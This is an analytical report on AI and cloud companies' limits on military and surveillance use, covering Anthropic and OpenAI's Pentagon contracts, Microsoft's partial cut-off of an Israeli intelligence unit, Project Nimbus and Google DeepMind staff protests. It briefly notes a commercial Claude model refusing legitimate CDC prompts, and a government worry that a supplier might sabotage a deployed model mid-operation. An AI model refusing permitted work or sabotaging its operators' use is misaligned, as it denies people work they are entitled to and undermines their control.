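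He suggested that Anthropic should ban the covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans, whether or not it is legal, and that the ban should extend beyond communications to data such as satellite imagery. It would not cover the analysis of data the government already lawfully holds. This is much clearer than Anthropic's phrase, but it would allow the city profile once the agency had the records, which is the use Amodei was most worried about. Some of the vagueness in the original comes from trying to cover a harm that surveillance law doesn't recognise.

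A defender of Anthropic can also reply that a vague permission is worse than a vague ban. If a customer is unsure whether a ban covers its plans, it has some reason to ask first, and the supplier has grounds to object. When the permission is vague, the customer resolves every doubtful case in its own favour. The word "appropriate" in Google's clause and in Directive 3000.09 is no better defined than "mass surveillance", but its vagueness favours the government.

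The reply creates a problem for the customer, because an army has to plan around whatever the supplier later decides its words mean. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. That is a good reason to define a ban carefully, but a weaker reason for having no ban. The two sides were trying to agree on a definition. Michael and Amodei traded draft language for three months, and on 4 March Michael wrote that "we are very close here". The reply also works only if the supplier finds out about the doubtful cases, which in classified work it usually does not.

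### What a supplier can see in a classified system

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that once Claude is running in the Pentagon's classified systems, the company cannot access the model or see how the Pentagon uses it, and has no technical means to disable or alter it. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these points as undisputed.

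On the commercial version of Claude, monitoring software can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker monitoring. The software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot update the model after installation, so changing it requires training a replacement. The court called the usage policy for national security work "a purely contractual limit".

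Some early accounts gave Anthropic more power than this. In March, thezvi wrote that its engineers could monitor queries and its classifiers could refuse them. The court's description is the better guide because it rests on evidence that the government did not rebut. Anthropic did have a strong motive to stress how little it could do, because the Pentagon had justified designating it a supply-chain risk partly by arguing that it might sabotage Claude during an operation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026) records that courts in California and Washington have since reached opposite results on the designation, with the Washington court ruling for the government in September. Anthropic's lack of access made it a safe supplier, but also prevented it from enforcing its own ban.

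Anthropic could learn of a breach only by hearsay, and one incident in the court record suggests what might happen if it asked about one. An Anthropic executive made a comment to a defence software vendor that Michael took as questioning Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show what the concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for calling Anthropic a national security threat. Other suppliers who hear something second-hand will probably hesitate to ask about it.

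OpenAI says it can see much more of how its model is used. It runs the model in the cloud with its own classifiers and has engineers with security clearances working with the customer. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need its own copy of the model on board. thezvi reports that Anthropic gave this argument little weight because it expected any such use to run through the cloud.

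If OpenAI's description is right, it can enforce more than Anthropic could, but the law may limit what its filters can block. thezvi reports that people on both sides of the Anthropic talks believed a company that had agreed to "all lawful" use could not legally build filters to refuse lawful requests. If that belief is right, which is uncertain, OpenAI's filters can block only what its contract forbids, and the March amendment gave OpenAI a basis for blocking surveillance queries that it otherwise lacked.

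The other limit came in June, when the White House memorandum told agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also told them to cut off companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct against this policy. A filter that refuses a commander's request looks a lot like preventing use. OpenAI described its control over its filters three months before the memorandum.

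### Checks that remain

A supplier in this position has a few checks left, including shaping the model before handing it over. Sarah Yager, who became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June, brought in international experts to type high-stakes prompts into the company's models, and engineers then adjusted the models based on the models' answers. Yager told a conference that this "had never been done before", Forlini reported. This can make a model more accurate about the laws of war, but it doesn't restrain a customer who never asks about them.

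The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model for their own purposes before approving it. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and only responds to feedback. The testers could catch a hidden refusal or a sabotaged model, but they have no reason to look for a forbidden use, since it has not happened yet.

A refusal that the company trains into the model applies wherever the model is used, even when nobody at the company is watching. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Built-in limits therefore do stop requests in practice, but they can stop legitimate ones. They also work poorly against surveillance, because a model that receives a table of times and places may be unable to tell whether it is planning bus routes or profiling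 a city's residents. Privacy International dismisses as a dream the idea that an AI could detect this kind of legal problem and prevent the processing.

Cleared staff can notice things a filter can't detect, such as what a project is for. But they see only the work the customer lets them see, and secrecy rules limit whom they can tell.

Audit rights would let the company, or an independent inspector with a security clearance, check the records of use. Neither OpenAI's published clauses nor Google's reported ones include such a right. This seems a missed opportunity, since Claude Gov already scores the risk of each prompt and someone could review the scores. An audit right would also fit the June memorandum more easily than a filter does, because the memorandum is about companies that can stop or change a system, and someone who only reads logs can do neither.

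A supplier's last check on how a customer uses its AI is its control over the next model. An installed model does not improve, so the customer has to keep coming back. According to Axios, Judge Gregory Katsas made this point against Anthropic at the May hearing, saying that the AI of three months later would be "totally different" from the one the Pentagon was using. He was describing the Pentagon's dependence on a company it distrusted. The same dependence gives the company a chance to refuse or renegotiate with each release, but only while its models are better than the ones its rivals will supply on easier terms.

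### Three questions for any red line

The 2026 contracts suggest asking who can amend any company's limit, who can see a breach, and who can stop one. These questions are as useful for the older pledges as for the Pentagon agreements.

| Limit | Who can amend it | Who can see a breach | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" terms alone | Government, by changing law or policy | Government | Government |
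| Anthropic's two bans, in classified systems | Both sides together | Government | Government; Anthropic can withhold the next model |
| OpenAI's weapons clause | Pentagon, where the clause depends on its own policy | Government and, by its own account, OpenAI | OpenAI, if its filters survive the June memorandum |
| OpenAI's surveillance clause, as amended | Both sides together | Government and, by its own account, OpenAI | OpenAI, on the same condition |
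| Google's reported clause | Both sides, but the government judges what is "appropriate" | Unknown, since the terms are classified | Government |
| Amazon's police moratorium | Amazon alone | The police force; AWS says it cannot see customers' activity | Amazon, by closing the account |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Meta alone | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

Companies and their critics have argued mostly about the wording, which decides who can amend a limit. The wording was the strongest part of Anthropic's bans, but they still depended on the customer's good faith because nobody outside the government could see a breach. Amazon's moratorium has a similar weakness. The company can close an account, but it has to learn of a breach from somebody else, often a person inside the customer's organisation who is willing to talk to a reporter.

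## Press exposure and campaigns against military cloud contracts

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft says it learned of this from the press. On 25 September it disabled some of the services it provided to the unit. Four months earlier it had investigated the same customer and cleared it. Microsoft relied on its standard terms of service both times, so the case is unusually good evidence of what makes a company enforce an existing limit.

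### A review that found nothing

Pressure on Microsoft began well before The Guardian's article. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and texts, then checked the results against its own targeting systems (Associated Press, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). Meanwhile No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees, was demanding that the company stop working for the Israeli military.

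In May, Microsoft (2025) responded that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or the ministry's work on other companies' clouds. It did not mention that it also does not look inside the files customers keep on Microsoft's own cloud, a gap that turned out to matter more.

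*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says the Microsoft review failed partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least to investigators. Some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200, and senior executives later had to consider whether staff there had concealed information. Microsoft has not confirmed this.

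The review's question, whether Microsoft's products had harmed people in Gaza, was also hard to answer from staff interviews and company documents. The Guardian's allegation was easier to check because it concerned one unit storing one kind of data in a known place.

### What the reporters had

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, worked with The Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call on *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The article draws on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that The Guardian obtained.

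In their account, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but Azure let it store the calls of millions. People on the project spoke of storing "a million calls an hour".

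By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other army units also bought cloud services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources told them that the unit's archive had been used to help plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank described searching it for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good reason. Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

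A Microsoft spokesperson told the reporters that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes and that the company had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, a denial that is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

### Investigating without opening the files

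On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by a technical consultancy, because the article had raised "additional and precise allegations". Covington's lawyers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, documents, emails and chat messages, and did not open any customer files.

Records like these can show how much storage a customer uses and in which country, which AI services it pays for, and what Microsoft's staff wrote to each other about the work, but not whether a particular file is a recording of a phone call. In his memo of 25 September, Smith therefore wrote that the evidence supported "elements of" The Guardian's reporting, and he named only the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. The Associated Press reported this as a finding that the ministry had violated Microsoft's terms. Smith did not quite write that, and neither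 did Microsoft in its June 2026 summary of the investigation, which left the findings unchanged.

Microsoft cut off the services anyway and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. It is reasonable to ask the customer to explain the files, because only the customer can open them. Microsoft has not reported what the ministry answered. This method works only if the supplier can switch the service off, which Anthropic could not do inside the Pentagon's classified systems.

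### What Microsoft switched off and what it kept

Microsoft has never listed the services it disabled, and it declined to tell the Associated Press whether the customer was Unit 8200. It still sells the Israeli defence ministry software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services, including language translation. According to the AP, translation was one of the steps the military used to turn intercepted calls into intelligence. The military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not explain how it would keep the same work from moving to one of them.

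In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft announced changes in five areas:

- stronger human rights checks before it signs contracts related to national security
- closer oversight of the security clearances that its staff hold in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies when circumstances change, with more attention to conflict zones
- clearer guidance to employees on acceptable uses and on when to raise a question
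- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously

The item on clearances addresses the most likely cause of the failed first review. An engineer who holds another government's security clearance may be forbidden to tell headquarters what a project is for. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a Guardian report that investigators had asked whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military. The reporting channel should also help, since it lets staff who suspect a breach report it without going to a newspaper.

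None of the five changes lets Microsoft see more of what a customer does or lets an outsider check Microsoft. Most were still in progress in June, and Microsoft said it was developing, reviewing or taking a closer look at them.

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli sales subsidiary, left after four years. Microsoft's announcement praised the subsidiary's growth and gave no reason for his departure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after head office investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took over management of the subsidiary. The Decoder pointed out that the June summary omits all of this.

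### What tipped the decision

Microsoft's terms of service were necessary to the result, but they cannot explain its timing, because they already gave the company the right to cut off a customer in May. Its reading of the terms did become more specific. In May it said they forbade harming people or affecting them in unlawful ways. In August, after The Guardian described the archive, it said they prohibited mass surveillance of civilians.

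The evidence from insiders changed between the two reviews, and it probably mattered most. When Microsoft cleared itself in May, the general allegation of mass surveillance was already public, and the Associated Press had linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. The August article added an account of that unit's archive of calls, including its location, the volume of data and internal documents that Microsoft could compare with its own copies. IHRB concluded that outside journalism and the legal review had triggered Microsoft's actions, not internal criticism and whistle-blowing. That distinction is too sharp, because the journalists got their facts from people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, whose whistle-blowing worked once it went through the press.

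Storing the data in the Netherlands exposed Microsoft to European law. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in a 2022 internal legal opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law, according to +972 Magazine. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The European Union's privacy regulation allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Microsoft in 2025 would have come to about $11 billion. Regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum, but the unit's business was worth little compared with the risk.

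It is still hard to prove that legal fear contributed to the September decision. Microsoft had always known where its servers were, and Smith attributed the decision to the company's privacy principles and did not mention European law. The best evidence of such fear comes from 2026, when Globes reported, according to The Decoder, that the conduct of Israeli military units might have exposed Microsoft to legal and regulatory risk in Europe. That report is more relevant to the management changes than to the original cut-off.

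Campaigners credit their protests for the cut-off. In the second half of August 2025, workers, former workers and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, paddled kayaks to executives' waterfront homes and held a sit-in at Smith's office. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer and an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, told KIRO 7 in *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) that the cut-off a month later was "validation that direct action works". But Microsoft had already hired Covington by the time of the sit-in.

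The protests probably did more by keeping attention on the subject beforehand. Microsoft cited its employees' concerns as a reason for the first review, which found nothing, and in September Smith announced the decision in a letter to staff that acknowledged that many of them cared about it. After more than a year of protest, a second review that found nothing would have been very hard to defend to them. On its own, though, the campaign had produced only the first review, and Microsoft had fired several of the protesters.

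Investors had the weakest claim to influence. In July 2025, 60 of them wrote to Microsoft to demand a review of how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. Together they held about $80 million of its shares, less than 0.003% of the company.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gives joint credit to public pressure, worker organising, investigative journalism and advocacy groups. That is fair, but it doesn't show which of them a future campaign could do without. A contract that faced much the same pressure but had different terms is a better guide.

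### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of Google and Amazon workers and outside groups, has opposed the contract since its early days. Protests began before the war in Gaza and grew during it. In April 2024, technology workers demonstrated outside Google's offices in New York. Neither company has announced a suspension like Microsoft's.

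For years Google answered its critics by citing its rules. In 2024 a spokesperson told reporters that the ministries using Nimbus had agreed to follow Google's ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy, which forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees the same that October when they asked how Nimbus fit with the company's AI principles. At the time, those principles still listed applications Google would refuse, but Google deleted the list four months later.

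The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites an overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement website. According to the overview, the government adjusted the suppliers' terms, only these "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and the government may make any use of any service in the suppliers' catalogues. Another document, which covers the marketplace for other firms' software on Nimbus, rules out restrictions "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules". The Finance Ministry refused to release the adjusted terms because they are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which of Google's usual prohibitions remain, if any. Google's spokesperson insisted that nothing had changed and declined to discuss the adjusted terms.

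In December 2020, before Google won the work, Edward du Boulay, one of its lawyers, warned executives that they would have to accept a non-negotiable contract on terms that favoured the Israeli government. He said Israel could change the contract without Google's consent, and Google would have "almost no ability" to sue for damages if the government breached the rules on permitted uses. He also told them that the business side believed this was the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world at the time.

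Later leaks revealed more of the contract's terms. *'No restrictions' and a secret 'wink'*, an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian republished by Pearls and Irritations, draws on Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a finalised version of the contract. It reports that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaches their terms of service, and requires them to secretly alert Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data. The contract runs for an initial seven years, and Israel can extend it.

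If the leaked clauses are accurate, Google and Amazon signed away the right to do what Microsoft did under its standard terms. Even if a campaign proved misuse beyond doubt, they would have to breach their contract to follow Microsoft. Israel seems to have planned for this kind of campaign. The investigators concluded that it inserted the controls because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the occupied territories.

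Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel, which, according to Globes, keeps government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft never signed such a dedicated contract, and it stored some of the Israeli military's data in Europe. Globes considered it the most vulnerable of the large cloud providers for that reason.

Two contracts are too few to prove that the terms made the difference. Nimbus is worth more than Unit 8200's business was to Microsoft. Reporters also had less precise evidence about what the Israeli military did on Google's and Amazon's systems than on Microsoft's, though that has begun to change for Amazon since the November 2026 leak about the Israeli military's photographs of Palestinians. Amazon has defended itself by saying that it cannot see what its customers do, which was also true of Microsoft.

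Campaigners had a much better chance of affecting the terms before Google and Amazon signed, but they mostly could not have known that. Du Boulay's warning became public four years after he wrote it.

### Where the calls went

Microsoft has kept the wording of its limit and now explains it more clearly than it did in May 2025. It has also enforced the limit against a paying military customer, which few companies have done. However, it did so only for part of that customer's use, and only after that use had gone on for about three years.

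As far as anyone outside the Israeli military can tell, Microsoft's crackdown on Unit 8200 did not protect the people in the recordings. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli officials told local reporters the unit had expected the move and backed up its data before it lost access. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that there would be "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. CBS News reported that intelligence sources had told The Guardian the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon Web Services, and that neither the army nor Amazon replied to the newspaper's questions about it. Microsoft acknowledged the reported move to a rival in its June summary.

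An official in that position would claim there was no damage whether or not that was true, so the claim is weak evidence. It is still plausible. EFF noted that Amazon was already storing intelligence data for the Israeli military, and one of the sources on the original project told the reporters that buying servers would have cost the army much less than using Microsoft's. But Sariel had gone to Microsoft because the army's own servers could not hold the archive, and the unit lost an area of Azure that engineers had spent years tailoring to it. The unit may therefore have suffered some delay and expense, but nobody has published evidence that it listens to fewer people.

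The cut-off may also have reduced Microsoft's influence over its remaining work for the ministry. According to The Decoder's summary of the Globes report, defence computing units have moved much of their work to Amazon and Google, and the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Those products raise fewer concerns, but Microsoft will have less to withhold in a future dispute. The army's more sensitive work will go to suppliers that are reportedly not allowed to restrict it.

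Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford and a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, expects other governments to draw a similar lesson. If companies cut off security agencies more often, agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He does not conclude that Microsoft was wrong, because a technology company may be the only outsider able to refuse. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and an intelligence service that failed to foresee the October 2023 attack has a strong incentive to collect more. He wants companies to publish in advance what they will allow. He cannot tell, for instance, whether Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme or only to hosting it, or whether the same unit is still allowed to use Excel.

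### How each side judges the result

Nasr called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but immediately added that most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was intact. His group still held that view a year later and wants the company to end the whole relationship. When Haimovich left, No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to hide its actions, The National (2026) reported. The campaign would have reason to be fairly satisfied if it opposed only one use of Azure, but it has made very little progress toward ending the relationship.

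The human rights groups responded more warmly. IHRB called Microsoft's steps extremely meaningful, and EFF thought they showed other cloud companies what was possible, but both wanted more. In a joint letter of 7 May 2026, EFF, Amnesty International, Access Now, Fight for the Future and 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. The June summary partly met the request for findings. It confirmed what Smith had already announced but did not name the disabled services.

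Microsoft described the June summary as its final update and wrote there that its principles "have held steady for decades". Even if they have, Unit 8200 was still able to build its archive on Azure, and Microsoft applied the principles only after outsiders told it what to look for.

Campaigners have since turned to regulators, who can act without Microsoft's consent. On 7 December 2026 the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the corporate watchdog Ekō asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an Israeli government app that Palestinians use to apply for permits to travel, work or get medical treatment. Applicants submit photographs and fingerprints, and must send a selfie with their location switched on to prove they have returned, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). i24NEWS's *Microsoft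 faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the groups submitted internal Microsoft documents from a whistleblower that link the app to a Microsoft data centre in Middenmeer. Amnesty's technologists separately found that Microsoft's Dutch servers process the app's requests.

The Israeli defence ministry's unit that runs Al Munasseq replied that the app is entirely voluntary and that Palestinians can get the same services in other ways. Microsoft promised to investigate and to answer regulators' questions. A permit system is a less obvious breach of Microsoft's terms than a secret archive of phone calls, since applicants know they are handing over their data. But the Dutch authority will apply European privacy law, which lets it fine Microsoft or order it to change how it handles the data, even if the company thinks its own terms allow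 the app. Ekō and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a similar complaint in Ireland in 2025.

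## What employees can and cannot hold in place

Google's employees have campaigned against Pentagon AI contracts twice. The company gave up the first contract in 2018 but signed the second in 2026. Employees supplied most of the pressure both times, so the two campaigns are a fairer test of what staff can do on their own than the Microsoft case. Microsoft's employees had help from journalists with leaked documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the employees.

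### Project Maven

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of the Pentagon's process for finding targets. In 2018, word spread among Google's staff that the company was working on it. About 4,000 signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Management resisted at first. Some of the protesters resigned in May, and in June Google said it would let the contract expire. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports for Fortune that the episode also made Google wary of other defence work.

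The employees got the cancellation they asked for but only part of the promise. The principles Google published that June ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers.

### The 2026 campaign

In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and a few friends wrote a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for limits like Anthropic's. About 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed it within a day or two, and The New York Times reported on it. The petition's protections covered only Americans, which Turner later regretted.

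Employees of Google and OpenAI also circulated a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which had nearly a thousand signatures according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories asked both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They thought the Pentagon was making each company fear that the other would give in, and that this worked only while nobody knew where the others stood.

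That describes the problem well, but the letter could not solve it. Staff at each company learned from it where the other company's staff stood, but the decision depended on what the other company's executives would do. The signers also did not commit to strike or resign if the executives ignored them. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, and people were still signing the letter afterwards.

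HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* compares three open letters. In one, a coalition that included No Tech for Apartheid and the Alphabet Workers Union asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's terms and tell workers about the companies' contracts with immigration agencies. All three companies had accepted "any lawful" terms by early May.

In April, DeepMind staff organised a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, where earlier demands had been for particular limits. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, the signatories argued that Google could neither monitor nor limit its AI on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances. More than 600 people signed, including directors and vice presidents, according to The Unvarnished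 AI Gazette's *Google employees ask Sundar Pichai to say no to classified military AI*. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune soon afterwards that the total had reached about a thousand.

News of the deal broke on 27 April. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would keep doing so. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

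| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | One programme, for analysing drone footage | Gemini models on classified networks, for any lawful purpose |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 250 in February, more than 600 in April, perhaps 1,000 by early May |
| Demand | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | Limits like Anthropic's, then no classified work at all |
| When staff began | After Google had started the work | Two months before Google signed |
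| Known resignations | Before Google decided | After Google signed |
| Management's response | Let the contract expire and published principles | Signed, and defended military work in a memo |

### Turner's account

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, July 2026) is the fullest inside account of the 2026 campaign. In it, Turner tells how he spent about two months trying to stop the deal. He is one participant with strong views, and nobody else has confirmed most of the private conversations he describes. But he is open about having failed, and the press reported some of what he describes, including the petition to Dean.

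Turner started in January with a different aim. Federal immigration officers had killed two people, and he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to their agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He thought executives were also prepared for strikes and sit-ins, and wouldn't change their minds even if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. But an AI lab depends heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he looked for the one whose departure would hurt most.

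Turner chose Dean, who was Google's 30th employee and co-led the Gemini project. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, so in Turner's view Dean had already agreed to leave if necessary. Turner distrusted larger coalitions because a company can offer a few members big retention bonuses and leave the rest unsure whether anyone else will go.

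Turner says senior managers kept assuring him through March that Google's leadership cared about these issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo predicting that it would, and pointed to the company's record of complying with the government in smaller matters, its large share of government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the managers.

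He also drafted an alternative on his own time, with 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules that specialists in military and surveillance law reviewed. It proposed a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, that would advise Dean and Pichai on government contracts and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Management could override the body, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose any override. Turner designed it this way so that nobody could weaken the rules as quietly as Google had weakened its 2018 principles.

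Turner offered Dean the job of heading the body over lunch on 17 March, and Dean did not accept. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer. Turner learned of the deal from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m.

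He concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown some independence earlier.

Turner's conclusions about Dean are the weakest part of his account. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have produced at least some binding limits. But threats sometimes fail, and Turner won't say what Dean told him at lunch. Dean had left Google by early August, though Turner added a note acknowledging that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal. The deal survived his departure, which counts somewhat against the theory that one indispensable person could have stopped it. But resigning three months after the signing gives much less leverage than threatening to resign beforehand.

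The campaign may have had more effect on the Pentagon than on Google. In March The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract over staff protests in 2018. A court brief supporting Anthropic, signed by Dean and other Google employees, added to their doubts. So some officials still trusted Google less because of the protest eight years later, after the company had deleted the principles that came out of it. Their distrust did not prevent the deal, and it may also have given the Pentagon another reason to want a clause denying Google any veto.

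### Google's position

Google says it still follows its principles. According to Turner's shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis told an interviewer after announcing the revised version in February 2025 that "nothing's changed about our principles". That claim is hard to defend if the principles include the list of refusals that Google had just deleted. It is closer to true if it refers to the general test of benefits against harms, which Google kept.

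Turner replies that a promise to weigh each case is not a principle, because nobody can break it. He also argues that a company cannot weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about. The second objection is stronger, because Google's review seems to work when reviewers know what a project is for. Turner credits an internal ethics review with Google's decision to stop bidding for a drone contract. Under an agreement that covers any lawful purpose, reviewers have no such specific project to reject.

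Hassabis and Turner also disagree about how to keep a promise under pressure. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement barred military and intelligence use of its technology, according to Hassabis. He later tried to get DeepMind a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then decided that trust and a seat "at the table" would do more good, since a board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis either. Turner replies that an executive in the same crisis acts with less transparency and has shares and friendships at stake.

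The 2026 agreement supports Turner's argument, since none of its known terms binds the Pentagon on weapons or surveillance. Outsiders cannot know what Hassabis prevented, though the dropped drone bid suggests that he or others prevented something. But an executive's influence over decisions is no use to employees as a safeguard if they can't tell whether it is working.

In October a Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows "a consistent process" for public-sector contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles. The spokesperson also said that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that Google's policies prohibit retaliation.

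### Leaving after the signature

Turner left on 9 June, about six weeks after the deal, and did not join another AI company. By July he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security. Mayrhofer wrote that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*).

Two DeepMind employees went public in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently, but began to doubt the company after learning about Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she stopped work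 the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday, and urged colleagues in her resignation letter to "stay human". The BBC spoke to several people who had left or were leaving, and Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes its report at length.

These resignations came one at a time over about five months, after management had made its decision. In 2018 the Maven protesters resigned in the weeks before Google announced its decision, so each resignation added to the pressure. Resigning after a decision can still draw attention to a contract, but it takes critics out of the company. Liguori had been active in the DeepMind union drive until she left. One current employee told the BBC that people who had joined for the original mission might leave and be replaced by early-career recruits, in what could be "a changing of the guard".

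Liguori's contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke out anyway and published the terms. As a result, DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses for existing staff, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union. If it does, the next employee to object will take less legal risk.

### The London union

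On 5 May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal, DeepMind workers in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Fortune called it a bid for the first union at a leading AI lab. The workers want Google to restore its pledge against weapons and unlawful surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. According to the CWU, they also want to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of Google's AI (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026).

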